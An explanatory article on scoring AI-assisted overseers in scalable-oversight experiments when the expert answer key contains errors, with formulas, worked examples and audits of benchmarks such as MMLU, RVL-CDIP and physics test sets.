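# Scoring AI-assisted overseers against an imperfect answer key

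## How oversight experiments use an expert answer key

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors. The usual ways of training a model depend on people telling good answers from bad ones, so they stop working when people can't. AI may be able to help. Someone who could not judge an answer alone might judge it well after questioning the model about it or hearing two models debate it. Researchers run experiments to find out whether and how well such help works.

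To score an oversight experiment, researchers need to know which answers were right. They usually rely on an answer key, a list of answers that experts supplied in advance. Experts make mistakes, and so do the people who copy and store their answers, so any sizeable key is likely to contain some wrong entries. The accuracy an experiment reports is therefore agreement with the key. The difference between this and true accuracy may be small or may decide the result, depending on how often the key is wrong and what the overseer does in those cases.

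"Overseer" here means the person, model or human-AI team whose verdicts the experiment scores. The oversight protocol is the procedure the overseer uses to reach a verdict. It may be a plain chat with an assistant, a debate in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or a consultancy in which one AI system argues for whichever answer the experimenters give it.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can check whether an overseer judged a model's answers correctly only if someone else can judge those answers. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposed choosing a task on which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then testing whether the weaker group, working with the model, can reproduce the stronger group's judgments. Cotra called this sandwiching. One of her examples was health advice from GPT-3, a language model that had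 been trained on a vast amount of writing about illness but tended to answer like a random internet user. People with no medical training would try to get sound advice from the model, and doctors would then judge whether they had succeeded.

The doctors must come in only at the end, because if they help along the way, the experiment no longer resembles the situation it stands for, in which there are no doctors to ask. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a working design built around this rule. The non-experts understand the task and try honestly, but they lack some knowledge or skill that it requires. The model has most of that knowledge but does not apply it reliably. The non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and then the experts judge whether they are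 right. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same division of labour to study people directing a language model on software they could not fully specify or check. Its expert does not help produce the final document and only grades how well it matches what the user wanted.

Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision a model can receive. The experts can make some errors, but the design works only if those errors are much rarer than the ones the experiment is looking for. That condition gets harder to meet as models and their overseers improve. In an appendix written in 2021, Cotra asked what to do once a model beats every human at a task and no better reference remains. Her tentative answer was that techniques that had worked in several domains, and for people at several skill levels, would probably keep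 working. If so, the scores that overseers get while experts can still grade them are a large part of the evidence for trusting those techniques later.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues also ran a first experiment whose design is a useful template. They used two existing sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on passages of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes to read a text that would ordinarily take 15 to 30. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the help of a chat model and a separate 100 without it. The scores cover four of the five participants.

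| Measured accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, plain prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone on both tasks, and improved on their own unaided scores by more. Bowman and colleagues offered this as a proof of concept, and there are reasons not to treat it as more than that. They excluded the fifth participant in each group for performing too well. On MMLU, that person scored 84% unaided, well above the model, but sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model on their own. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, later reanalysed the data and found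 that on MMLU the assisted participants were less likely to be right when they talked with the model for more than one turn. This pattern is only suggestive, since harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. They suspect that part of the gain came from participants answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which raises the score without anyone catching the model in an error.

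Bowman and colleagues also depart from Cotra's design in a way that matters more for scoring, which they call "Labels in Place of Experts". Instead of having experts grade the answers, they compared each answer with the one stored in the dataset, which takes little effort and lets anyone repeat the measurement. They acknowledge that without experts they cannot easily measure the best performance an expert could have drawn from the model. Another drawback is that a stored label stays the same, whereas an expert can read the argument for an unexpected answer and reconsider. Participants also saw the stored answer after each question so that they could learn which strategies worked. Any wrong label would therefore have given them wrong feedback, though they seem to have learned little from any of the feedback, since their accuracy rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves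 of the assisted work.

The source of the stored answers differs by dataset. For MMLU, graduate and undergraduate students collected questions from free online sources such as practice exams (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to compose questions and other people to answer them with the whole text and no time limit. They used the majority answer as the key and discarded questions that had no majority answer or that most annotators found ambiguous or unanswerable, keeping 88.4%. In about 4% of cases, the question's writer had marked a different answer from the key.

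The figures in the bottom row of the table are of a different kind from the rest. The MMLU figure of 89.8% is an estimate, because no experts sat the test. Hendrycks and colleagues used the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile where they could find them and made what they call an "educated guess" elsewhere. The QuALITY figure is a measurement of agreement with the answer key. Pang and colleagues had three new annotators answer 367 questions, and the majority answer matched the key on 93.5% of them. The remaining 6.5% includes both mistakes by the new annotators and mistakes in the key, and the percentage alone does not show how much comes from each.

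The people behind an "expert" answer key may not be experts in its subject. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments in experiments on debate and consultancy. Their key consists of 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. They wrote the statements themselves and list as a limitation that no domain expert verified them.

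### The experiment as a diagnostic study

Medicine has the same problem and a much larger literature on it. A researcher measuring how well a new blood test detects a disease must compare its results with a benchmark, which is rarely perfect. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) reviewed 209 articles on how to evaluate a test without a perfect benchmark. They call the test under evaluation the index test, and the benchmark, ideally the best test available for the same condition, the reference standard. A gold standard is a reference standard that never errs. Using a reference standard that does err produces what they call reference standard bias.

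An oversight experiment fits this scheme well, with the overseer as the index test and the answer key as the reference standard. Each AI answer takes the place of a patient, and the condition to detect is a flaw in the answer. Rejecting an answer corresponds to a positive test result, and accepting it corresponds to a negative one. Some datasets already have this form. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics and other fields, which experts had either confirmed as correct or annotated with specific errors.

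When a question has two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other, so the scheme loses nothing. With four options, however, an overseer can rightly reject the AI's answer and then pick another wrong one, and an overseer and a key that are both wrong may still disagree. The definitions below assume two options.

Researchers have begun to borrow the medical terms. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) studied a language model that judged whether other models' clinical answers were dangerously overconfident. He used the term "index test" for this model and "reference standard" for a panel of three physicians who did not know which system had written each answer. The model flagged every answer that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but cleared only 55% of those they considered safe. Both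 figures assume that the majority was right. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* notes that diagnostic studies in general can seldom establish the condition with certainty, so they can measure only how well the index test and reference standard agree.

### Definitions and a worked example

Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 400 are flawed and 600 are sound. The answer key mislabels 10% of each group. The overseer flags 75% of the flawed answers and passes 90% of the sound ones.

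| The AI's answer is really | The key labels it | Overseer flags | Overseer passes | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flawed | Flawed (key right) | 270 | 90 | 360 |
| Flawed | Sound (key wrong) | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound | Sound (key right) | 54 | 486 | 540 |
| Sound | Flawed (key wrong) | 6 | 54 | 60 |

True accuracy, *a*, is the share of items on which the overseer is actually right. The overseer correctly flags 300 answers (270 + 30) and correctly passes 540 (486 + 54), so *a* = 840/1,000 = 0.84.

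Measured accuracy, *m*, is the share of items on which the overseer agrees with the key. They agree when both are right (270 + 486 items) and, because there are only two options, when both are wrong (10 + 6 items), so *m* = 772/1,000 = 0.772.

The key error rate, *e*, is the share of items on which the key is wrong: (40 + 60)/1,000 = 0.10.

The shared-error share, *s*, is the fraction of those 100 items on which the overseer is also wrong. Here it is (10 + 6)/100 = 0.16.

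Sensitivity is the share of truly flawed answers that the overseer flags, 300/400 = 0.75. Specificity is the share of truly sound answers that the overseer passes, 540/600 = 0.90. Which rate gets which name depends on whether the overseer is treated as detecting flawed answers or correct ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines sensitivity as the chance that a judge recognises a *correct* answer, which swaps the two terms.

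An experimenter never sees the first column of the table and has only the key to go by. According to the key, 420 answers are flawed, and the overseer flagged 276 of them. Another 580 are sound, and the overseer passed 496 of them. The apparent sensitivity is therefore 0.66 and the apparent specificity 0.86. Both are below the true values, even though the overseer's decisions are the same.

The last term, conditional independence, means that once the truth of an item is fixed, knowing whether one rater errs doesn't help predict whether another does. The errors in the table meet this condition. Among flawed answers, the overseer misses 90 of the 360 that the key gets right and 10 of the 40 that it gets wrong, a quarter in both cases. Among sound answers, the overseer wrongly flags a tenth whether the key is right or wrong. Because the errors are conditionally independent and the key mislabels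 flawed and sound answers equally often, *s* equals the overseer's overall error rate of 0.16. The overseer and the key still agree far more often than they would if each labeled answers by coin toss, because both are usually right.

The assumption can easily fail in practice. If the overseer and the author of the key learned from the same outdated textbook, they will tend to make mistakes on the same items. Medical reporting guidelines do little to prevent this. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for disease around the root of a tooth, covers five guidelines under which researchers should describe their reference standard. None includes an item on whether the reference label was obtained independently of the index test. The review also cites a label with a sensitivity of only 0.27 against examination of the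 tissue itself, so a carefully described reference can still miss most of the disease.

### How keys go wrong

The simplest errors are slips. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-examine 5,700 of the benchmark's questions, and found cases where the original source gives B as the answer but MMLU has C. Some chemistry questions ran over several lines, and the software that read them in turned part of the question into option A and lost option D. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a set of contract-review labels from professional reviewers, where the program that loaded the labels reversed some of the reviewers' decisions.

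Other errors are inherited from the source of the questions. Many of MMLU's formal logic questions have wrong answers, mostly on items from one educational website. In one of them, the key marks a formula as correct and another as incorrect, though the two differ only by a redundant pair of brackets. Gema and colleagues could not establish the cause. A key can also reproduce a model's tendencies. In the code-quality benchmark of *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, people scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to imitate those scores labelled the other 39.

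Other questions cannot be answered as written. An econometrics item in MMLU refers to an "equation 16" that is missing from the question, and law items assume United States law without specifying it. In cases of real disagreement, the question may be clear, but competent sources conflict. Gema and colleagues found one reputable data source that supports the key on how corrupt Ethiopians considered their political parties in 2013, and another that contradicts it. Estimates of a key's error rate also depend on fallible raters, and Gema and colleagues' own annotators did not always agree on which questions were faulty. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, was 1.0 for formal logic and 0.64 for human sexuality.

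The term "label noise" can cover two different problems: wrong keys and questions with no single right answer. If the key is wrong, an overseer who finds the right answer loses a point, but researchers can in principle correct the entry and score again. When two options are equally defensible, there is no single right answer to put in the key, and "true accuracy" has no clear meaning for that item until someone decides what should count as right. Such items need another way of scoring, for example against probabilities. The rate *e* counts only wrong keys.

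Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty, but only 1.42% count towards *e*, because they have a clear question, a single right answer among the options, and a key that names a different one. Another 1.54% have several right answers, 0.62% have no right answer among the options, 2.47% have unclear questions, and 0.44% have unclear options. At those rates, a sample of 100 questions, the size that Bowman and colleagues used, would contain one or two wrong keys and about five questions with some other fault. This is only a rough guide to their experiment, because they used MMLU's validation set after its maintainers had repaired some formatting errors, whereas Gema and colleagues examined the test set. Error rates also vary widely by subject. The annotators found wrong keys in 33 of 100 virology questions, so an oversight experiment that used virology would have an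 *e* of about 0.33. They found wrong keys in 21 of 100 college chemistry questions and no faults at all in philosophy.

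## The highest score a flawed key allows

Someone who knew the correct answer to all 100 MMLU virology questions would score at most 67%, because 33 of the answers in the key are wrong. Every flawed key limits the highest possible score for such a person in this way. An ordinary overseer's score is a little harder to work out, because the overseer will sometimes make the same mistake as the key and get credit for it.

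### From true accuracy to measured accuracy

On a question with two options, the overseer is either right or wrong and so is the key, which gives four cases. Their shares of all items are:

| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Key right | *a* − *e*(1 − *s*) | 1 − *a* − *es* |
| Key wrong | *e*(1 − *s*) | *es* |

The definitions of *e* and *s* give the bottom row, and subtracting the bottom row from the totals gives the top row. For example, the overseer is right on a share *a* of all items. The bottom row accounts for *e*(1 − *s*) of all items in that share, so the top row accounts for *a* − *e*(1 − *s*).

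Measured accuracy is the sum of the two cells in which the overseer and the key agree:

*m* = *a* − *e*(1 − *s*) + *es* = *a* + *e*(2*s* − 1).

For the overseer in the earlier worked example, this is 0.84 + 0.10 × (0.32 − 1) = 0.772, the same figure that counting gave. An overseer loses a deserved point on each key error they avoid and gains an undeserved point on each one they share, so measured accuracy is too low when *s* is below one half and too high when *s* is above it.

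What makes *s* large or small is a subject of its own. When errors are conditionally independent and the key errs equally often on both kinds of item, as in the worked example, *s* = 1 − *a* and the identity becomes

*m* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

An overseer who tosses a coin still scores 50%, and a perfect overseer scores 1 − *e*. The second result doesn't require independent errors, because a perfect overseer shares no errors with the key, so *s* = 0.

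With *k* options, two wrong answers match only if they are the same wrong answer. Suppose that errors are independent and that the overseer's wrong choices fall evenly on the *k* − 1 wrong options. Then

*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*/(*k* − 1).

On four-option questions, an overseer with *a* = 0.84 and a key with *e* = 0.10 would agree on 76.1% of items, compared with 77.2% on two-option questions. The four-option figure assumes that the wrong options are equally tempting, which they rarely are. If the overseer's errors and the key's errors on a question always fell on the same wrong option, agreement would return to 77.2%. The ceiling for a perfect overseer is 1 − *e* whatever the number of options.

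### Rare flaws and the ceiling on sensitivity

A key can be very accurate overall and still limit the most important score to a low maximum. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. The key has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, so it labels 90 of the flawed outputs correctly and mislabels 27 of the 900 sound ones as flawed. It makes 37 errors and is 96.3% accurate.

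The key labels 117 outputs as flawed, but 27 of them are not. A perfect overseer would flag the 90 that are flawed and pass the other 27, so its measured sensitivity would be 90/117, or 77%. Although it misses no flawed outputs, a reader would conclude that it misses almost a quarter of them.

The ceiling here is the proportion of the key's "flawed" labels that are correct, which medical statisticians call the positive predictive value. If *p* is the share of outputs that are truly flawed, the ceiling on measured sensitivity is

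*p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*)(1 − specificity)],

where both rates are the key's. It depends heavily on *p*. The same key, with the same two rates, gives these results as flaws become rarer:

| Flawed outputs per 1,000 | Key's accuracy | Perfect overseer's measured sensitivity | Perfect overseer's measured specificity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 93.5% | 97% | 91% |
| 100 | 96.3% | 77% | 99% |
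| 20 | 96.9% | 38% | 99.8% |

As flaws become rarer, the key's accuracy rises, but the highest sensitivity an overseer can score falls sharply. Sound outputs then make up nearly the whole set, so even a 3% error rate on them produces more false "flawed" labels than there are real flaws. Reporting only the key's overall accuracy hides this drop, which matters because many safety monitors are meant to catch rare flaws.

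A perfect overseer would score at this ceiling, but an overseer who flags everything would exceed it, with a measured sensitivity of 100%. In the example with 100 flawed outputs, any overseer who beats 77% must flag some of the 27 sound outputs that the key mislabels. A developer who insisted on 95% would select for overseers who reject at least 22 of those sound outputs.

### Headroom that is only key error

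When scores level off below 100%, the missing points may overstate what the systems still can't do, because some or all of them may be points that no correct answer could win. Ansari, Sun and colleagues investigated a case where this seemed likely in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026). Leading language models scored poorly on physics benchmarks, yet physicists who used the models reported that they were very capable. For the study, physicists examined the questions, keys and model answers of six benchmarks and sorted the apparent failures by cause.

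A model error required a sound question, a correct key and a wrong answer from the model. A grader error meant that the model's answer matched a correct key but the scoring procedure marked it wrong. One benchmark's software gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is equal. Experiments in which the overseer picks one of two options avoid this problem. A benchmark error was a defect in the question or the key. One question about the apparent angles between stars asked for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, but a slip in the last line of arithmetic made the key's answer −√2. The model gave the correct answer, 2 − √2.

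The table shows their attributions, along with the average score over repeated attempts of GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, before and after the corrections.

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions, before and after | Score (%), before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 |
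| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 |

On the first four benchmarks, the auditors reviewed 250 questions on which the original scoring had rejected the model's answers. They attributed 143 of these rejections to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model. Including the other two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, brings the totals to 194, 95 and 19 out of 308. The smaller set gives a cleaner breakdown because the auditors could not identify grader errors on those two benchmarks.

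UGPhysics, a collection of undergraduate exercises, is the clearest example of a benchmark with less room for improvement than its scores suggest. A score of 83% leaves fewer than 17 points to gain, because the auditors found defects in 18 of the 100 questions. Only one of the 22 rejected answers was the model's own mistake.

The rise on HLE-Physics, the physics part of an expert-written test called Humanity's Last Exam, is harder to interpret because the auditors removed defective questions there instead of repairing them, and looked for defects only among the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. The model had already matched the key at least once on each of the other 104 questions, which make up most of the 116 that remained. Multiplying the scores by the number of questions gives about 95 accepted answers before the audit and 91 after it, so the percentage rose because there were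 fewer questions. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model often solved the excluded questions correctly despite a wrong key, so they did not simply discard its failures. Even so, the model's earlier results helped determine which questions counted toward its 78.7% score.

CMT-Benchmark, which has 50 questions on condensed matter theory, gives a better comparison. Experts repaired 29 of its 30 defective questions and dropped the other, and the study used the same grader throughout. The score still rose by 26 points. But counting defective questions does not give an estimate of *e*. If a perfect physicist lost the point on all 30, the ceiling would be 40%, yet the model scored 61% before any repair. Some of the defects were missing assumptions, and a model that guesses the usual assumption can still reach the intended answer.

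The official answers to CritPt, a set of 70 research-level problems, are not public, so the auditors derived their own. Against those answers, the model scored 82.6% on 56 problems before any questions were reworded. The auditors did not cover the other 14 problems, which may have been harder. But even if the model had failed all 14 and the two problems that the auditors later excluded, its corrected score would be about 67% on all 70, twice the reported score.

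The number of model errors is less certain than it appears in the table. When a question was defective, the auditors recorded a benchmark error even if the model's answer was also wrong. Two reviewers independently classified 196 of the 250 rejected cases and disagreed on 56 of them, and a third review settled each dispute. Most of the disputes were over whether to blame the benchmark or the grader, which doesn't affect the number of model errors. But in 22 of them, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not, and that is more than the 12 cases finally classified as model errors. Reviewers also saw an AI-written preliminary review, which may have influenced them.

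### Scores above the ceiling

A system sometimes scores higher than a perfect one would. If its errors are independent of the key's and *e* is below one half, its measured accuracy can't exceed 1 − *e*, except by sampling luck. A score clearly above 1 − *e* is evidence that the system reproduces the key's mistakes, and the size of the excess shows how many.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes an extreme case. RVL-CDIP, the standard test of document classification, is a set of 400,000 scanned pages released through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. A model must sort the pages into 16 categories such as letter, invoice and questionnaire. Larson and Leach reviewed the whole collection and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, so a perfect classifier would score about 89.5%. All but three of the published results they list are higher than that,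 and the best published accuracy is 98.8%.

The test set has about 40,000 pages, so roughly 4,200 carry a wrong label if the test set is like the rest of the data. A model that scores 98.8% disagrees with the labels on only 480 pages. Even if all 480 are mislabelled, the model must have given the same wrong label as the key on the other 3,720, or 89% of the key's errors, so its true accuracy is at most 90.7%. In general, a system reproduces at least 1 − (1 − *m*)/*e* of the key's errors, where *m* is its measured score and *e* is the key's error rate. If the test set's error rate were only 5%, the model would still have reproduced at least 76% of the errors.

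The models can do this because they train on 320,000 pages labelled in the same way. Some of the matches probably come from memory, since 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Duplicates are unlikely to account for all the matches, unless they are far more common among mislabelled pages than elsewhere. The errors must also have patterns that a model can learn. Error rates vary by document type, from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

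Some of these errors are also debatable. RVL-CDIP's creators never published definitions of the categories and conceded that they were not perfectly distinct. Larson and Leach wrote their own criteria and counted a label as wrong if it broke them, but a model trained on the original labels may have learned a different, consistent convention. Either way, a score of 98.8% shows close agreement with the original labels, which doesn't establish that the model sorts 98.8% of documents correctly.

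A model can be right more often than the labels used to score it, contrary to what Larson and Leach argue, but its score will not show this. When Larson and Leach repaired the labels, removed the overlap between training and test pages and fixed the other defects, the best model they retrained reached 96.5%, well above the 90.7% that the record-holder could have achieved by the same criteria. A perfect score on the original labels would have required copying every error, so using that score to choose between models near the top of the table would have favoured the one that copied errors better.

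In a small experiment, a score slightly above the ceiling means much less. If a key is wrong on 10% of a large pool of questions, a random sample of 100 will include 10 of those questions on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so a perfect overseer could easily score 93%.

### Estimating the ceiling from expert agreement

Researchers can rarely afford to re-examine a whole key, so they often use a second expert. Suppose two experts answer the same two-option questions, each is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

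*A* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which gives *q* = [1 + √(2*A* − 1)]/2.

In the quadratic's second solution, both experts do worse than chance. If one expert's answers serve as the key, the ceiling is that expert's accuracy, *q*. The agreement rate is lower than the ceiling because both the key's mistakes and the second expert's reduce it. Pang and colleagues' new annotators agreed with the QuALITY key on 93.5% of questions. Under the four-option version of the formula, the key and the annotators account for about equal shares of the disagreement, so the ceiling is near 96.7%, far above the 76.8% that assisted people scored in the 2022 experiment.

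The method matters more when experts disagree a lot. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Ten researchers scored LLM-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, and the key for each pair is one researcher's preference. Other researchers' scores agreed with the key an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%.

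With *A* = 0.77, the formula gives *q* = 0.867, so the key would be right on 86.7% of pairs and a perfect judge would score 86.7%. The 77% line labelled "expert human performance" on the published charts is therefore the score of another fallible expert, and a model could exceed it without copying the key's mistakes. Fable 5 measured 60%, and inverting the identity for independent errors gives it a true accuracy of (0.60 − 0.133)/(1 − 0.265), or about 64%.

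These figures assume that the two experts are equally accurate, which is unlikely given how Baig and colleagues filtered the pairs. They kept a pair only if the researcher who supplied the key reported strong confidence after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The researchers who checked the key could have any level of confidence. If the accuracies *q*₁ and *q*₂ differ, the agreement rate *A* determines only the product (2*q*₁ − 1)(2*q*₂ − 1), which equals 2*A* − 1. If the key were right 95% of the time, the checkers would be right 80% of the time, the ceiling would be 95%, and correcting for errors in the key would raise Fable 5's score only from 60% to 61%.

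Because of the filtering, the 77% figure also covers only selected pairs, so it doesn't measure the researchers' judgment in general. Before discussion and without a confidence filter, researchers scoring proposals for the same prompt agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues justified the filters by showing that they raised agreement in this same small dataset, so the final figure may be somewhat inflated.

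In 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals answered different prompts, and often no other researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal separately, often from different people, and compared the two. If one scorer is harsh and the other generous, the comparison can show a preference that neither holds. Baig and colleagues think the 77% figure slightly underestimates agreement for this reason. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Baig and colleagues also left out seven pairs in which the sampled scores tied, which probably raises agreement.

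Some proposals appeared in as many as 40 of the 166 pairs that passed the filters, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs. The agreement rate ranged from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs were dropped. The formula converts these estimates as follows.

| Agreement rate | Implied ceiling | Fable 5's measured 60% becomes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 82% | 66% |
| 77% | 87% | 64% |
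| 83% | 91% | 62% |

The assumption that the researchers err independently is harder to defend than any one of these rates. They came from two organisations, worked from the same rubric and may well share assumptions about which research is promising. Shared mistakes raise agreement and make the key look more accurate than it is. Whenever two people disagree on a two-option question, one of them is wrong, so a disagreement rate of 23% means that they err at least 11.5% of the time on average, whether or not their errors are independent. Their average accuracy can't be above 88.5%, but it could be far below 86.7%. One researcher also supplied the key for 38 of the 92 pairs, so that person's blind spots could affect much of the key.

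Two researchers can disagree without either being mistaken. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions. They traced 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal and another 21% to researchers giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. Even if neither weighting is wrong, the formula counts one of the two researchers as mistaken.

The data allow a rough check of the simple model. If two equally accurate, independent experts disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so Fable 5 should match the key on half of the pairs where most of the checkers rejected the key. Where the checkers supported the key, it should match about 63% of the time. The observed rates were 56% and 64%. These are consistent with the model, but the first comes from only 16 pairs, so the check could reveal only a large error. The whole benchmark is also small, which makes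 each model's score uncertain by about ten points either way. Fable 5's corrected score has a range of roughly 50% to 77%, much wider than the four points the correction adds.

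## Overseers marked wrong for being right

An ordinary overseer loses points both for real errors and for correct answers that the key rejects. The proportion of each starts to matter when researchers look at individual verdicts, for example to study why people accept bad advice or to reward a critic for the flaws it finds.

### The key's share of marked errors

An overseer's marked errors are the items on which they disagree with the key, a share 1 − *m* of the total. The key is at fault where it is wrong and the overseer is right, which happens on a share *e*(1 − *s*) of all items. The key's share of the marked errors is therefore

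*e*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *m*).

The overseer in the first worked example disagreed with the key on 228 of 1,000 answers. The overseer was right on 84 of those, so 37% of the errors marked against it were mistakes in the key.

In the independent case, where *s* = 1 − *a*, the share becomes

*ae*/[*ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)].

An overseer as accurate as the key is right in half of the cases where the two disagree. If the key's error rate *e* is 0.05, this happens when the overseer's accuracy *a* is 0.95. A more accurate overseer is right in most of these cases.

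| Overseer's true accuracy | Key's share, *e* = 1% | Key's share, *e* = 5% | Key's share, *e* = 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 1% | 7% | 14% |
| 75% | 3% | 14% | 25% |
| 90% | 8% | 32% | 50% |
| 95% | 16% | 50% | 68% |
| 98% | 33% | 72% | 84% |
| 99% | 50% | 84% | 92% |

An overseer who improves from 95% to 98% accuracy makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but if 5% of the key is wrong, 72% of the answers still marked wrong are actually right. The gap between true and measured accuracy also grows as the overseer improves. It equals *e*(2*a* − 1), where *e* is the key's error rate and *a* is the overseer's true accuracy, so it is one point for an overseer at 60% and nearly five for one at 98%.

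Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to find wrong labels. They gave 114 models questions from seven benchmarks and fitted a curve for each question, relating a model's general ability to its chance of matching the key. The curve normally rises, but it can fall when the key is wrong, because stronger models are more likely to give the right answer, which doesn't match the key. Of the 200 questions with the clearest sign of a falling curve, 95% had wrong labels, excluding questions with no objective answer. The check of these labels relied on strong language models' judgments, so it may share some of their mistakes.

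### Answers that a corrected key accepts

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, directly measured the key's share of the errors. Word sense disambiguation means choosing which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. Three lexicographers reviewed 363 suspicious items out of 4,917. Where at least two of them agreed on a meaning, it became the new label, and the study dropped 56 items that they could not settle. This changed 211 labels. In a sentence about talks over the past week, for example, the existing key labelled "week" as seven days starting on a Sunday, but all three lexicographers, working separately, chose "any seven days".

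Philippov and colleagues then scored the same predictions against both keys. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 are general language models, and ConSeC and BEM are older systems trained specifically for this task. The counts of marked errors below come from the rounded accuracies.

| System | Accuracy, old key | Marked errors | Right under new key | Key's share | Newly marked wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
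| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 399 | 190 | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.9% | 394 | 177 | 45% | 17 |
| ConSeC | 84.2% | 768 | 113 | 15% | 79 |
| BEM | 79.3% | 1,006 | 95 | 9% | 79 |

Nearly half of the answers marked as GPT-5.5's errors were correct, although only 4.3% of the labels were wrong. The formula for independent errors gives a share of about 50% for GPT-5.5 and 15% for BEM. BEM's actual share was lower because it often made the same mistake as the old key.

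The way items were selected favoured GPT-5.5. Lexicographers reviewed an item only if at least six of eight GPT-5.5 runs disputed its label, so errors that GPT-5.5 shared with the key mostly went undetected. Claude Fable 5 came out after the selection and gained almost as much, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to GPT-5.5. The new labels are also less certain than they appear in the table, because the lexicographers were unanimous on only 124 of the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the set.

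*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested an even stronger system, GPT-6 Astra, on 50 unpublished research calculations supplied by physicists. Most would take a world expert up to about a day. The first grading marked several of Astra's answers wrong. The organisers went back to the physicists who had set those problems and found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the physicists corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

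Several of the marked errors were therefore mistakes in the answer key, and only one was the model's. The problems called for numbers that are hard to guess, so Astra and the corrected solutions are unlikely to have agreed by chance. Even the remaining error is debatable, because no model solved the problem, which was to recover an equation from a curve, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution relies on a play on the question's wording.

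### Lenient and strict rescoring

Researchers who find errors in an answer key have to decide which answers to accept instead. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares two policies for this on ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that one image classifier got wrong at all 324 zoom settings tried. This selection method picks up mislabelled pictures as well as hard ones, because even a correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong. About half of the pictures come from ImageNet, a standard image collection that people have since relabelled. By the new labels, the benchmark accepted no correct answer for 32% of these pictures, whereas 11% of the labels in the original ImageNet pool were wrong.

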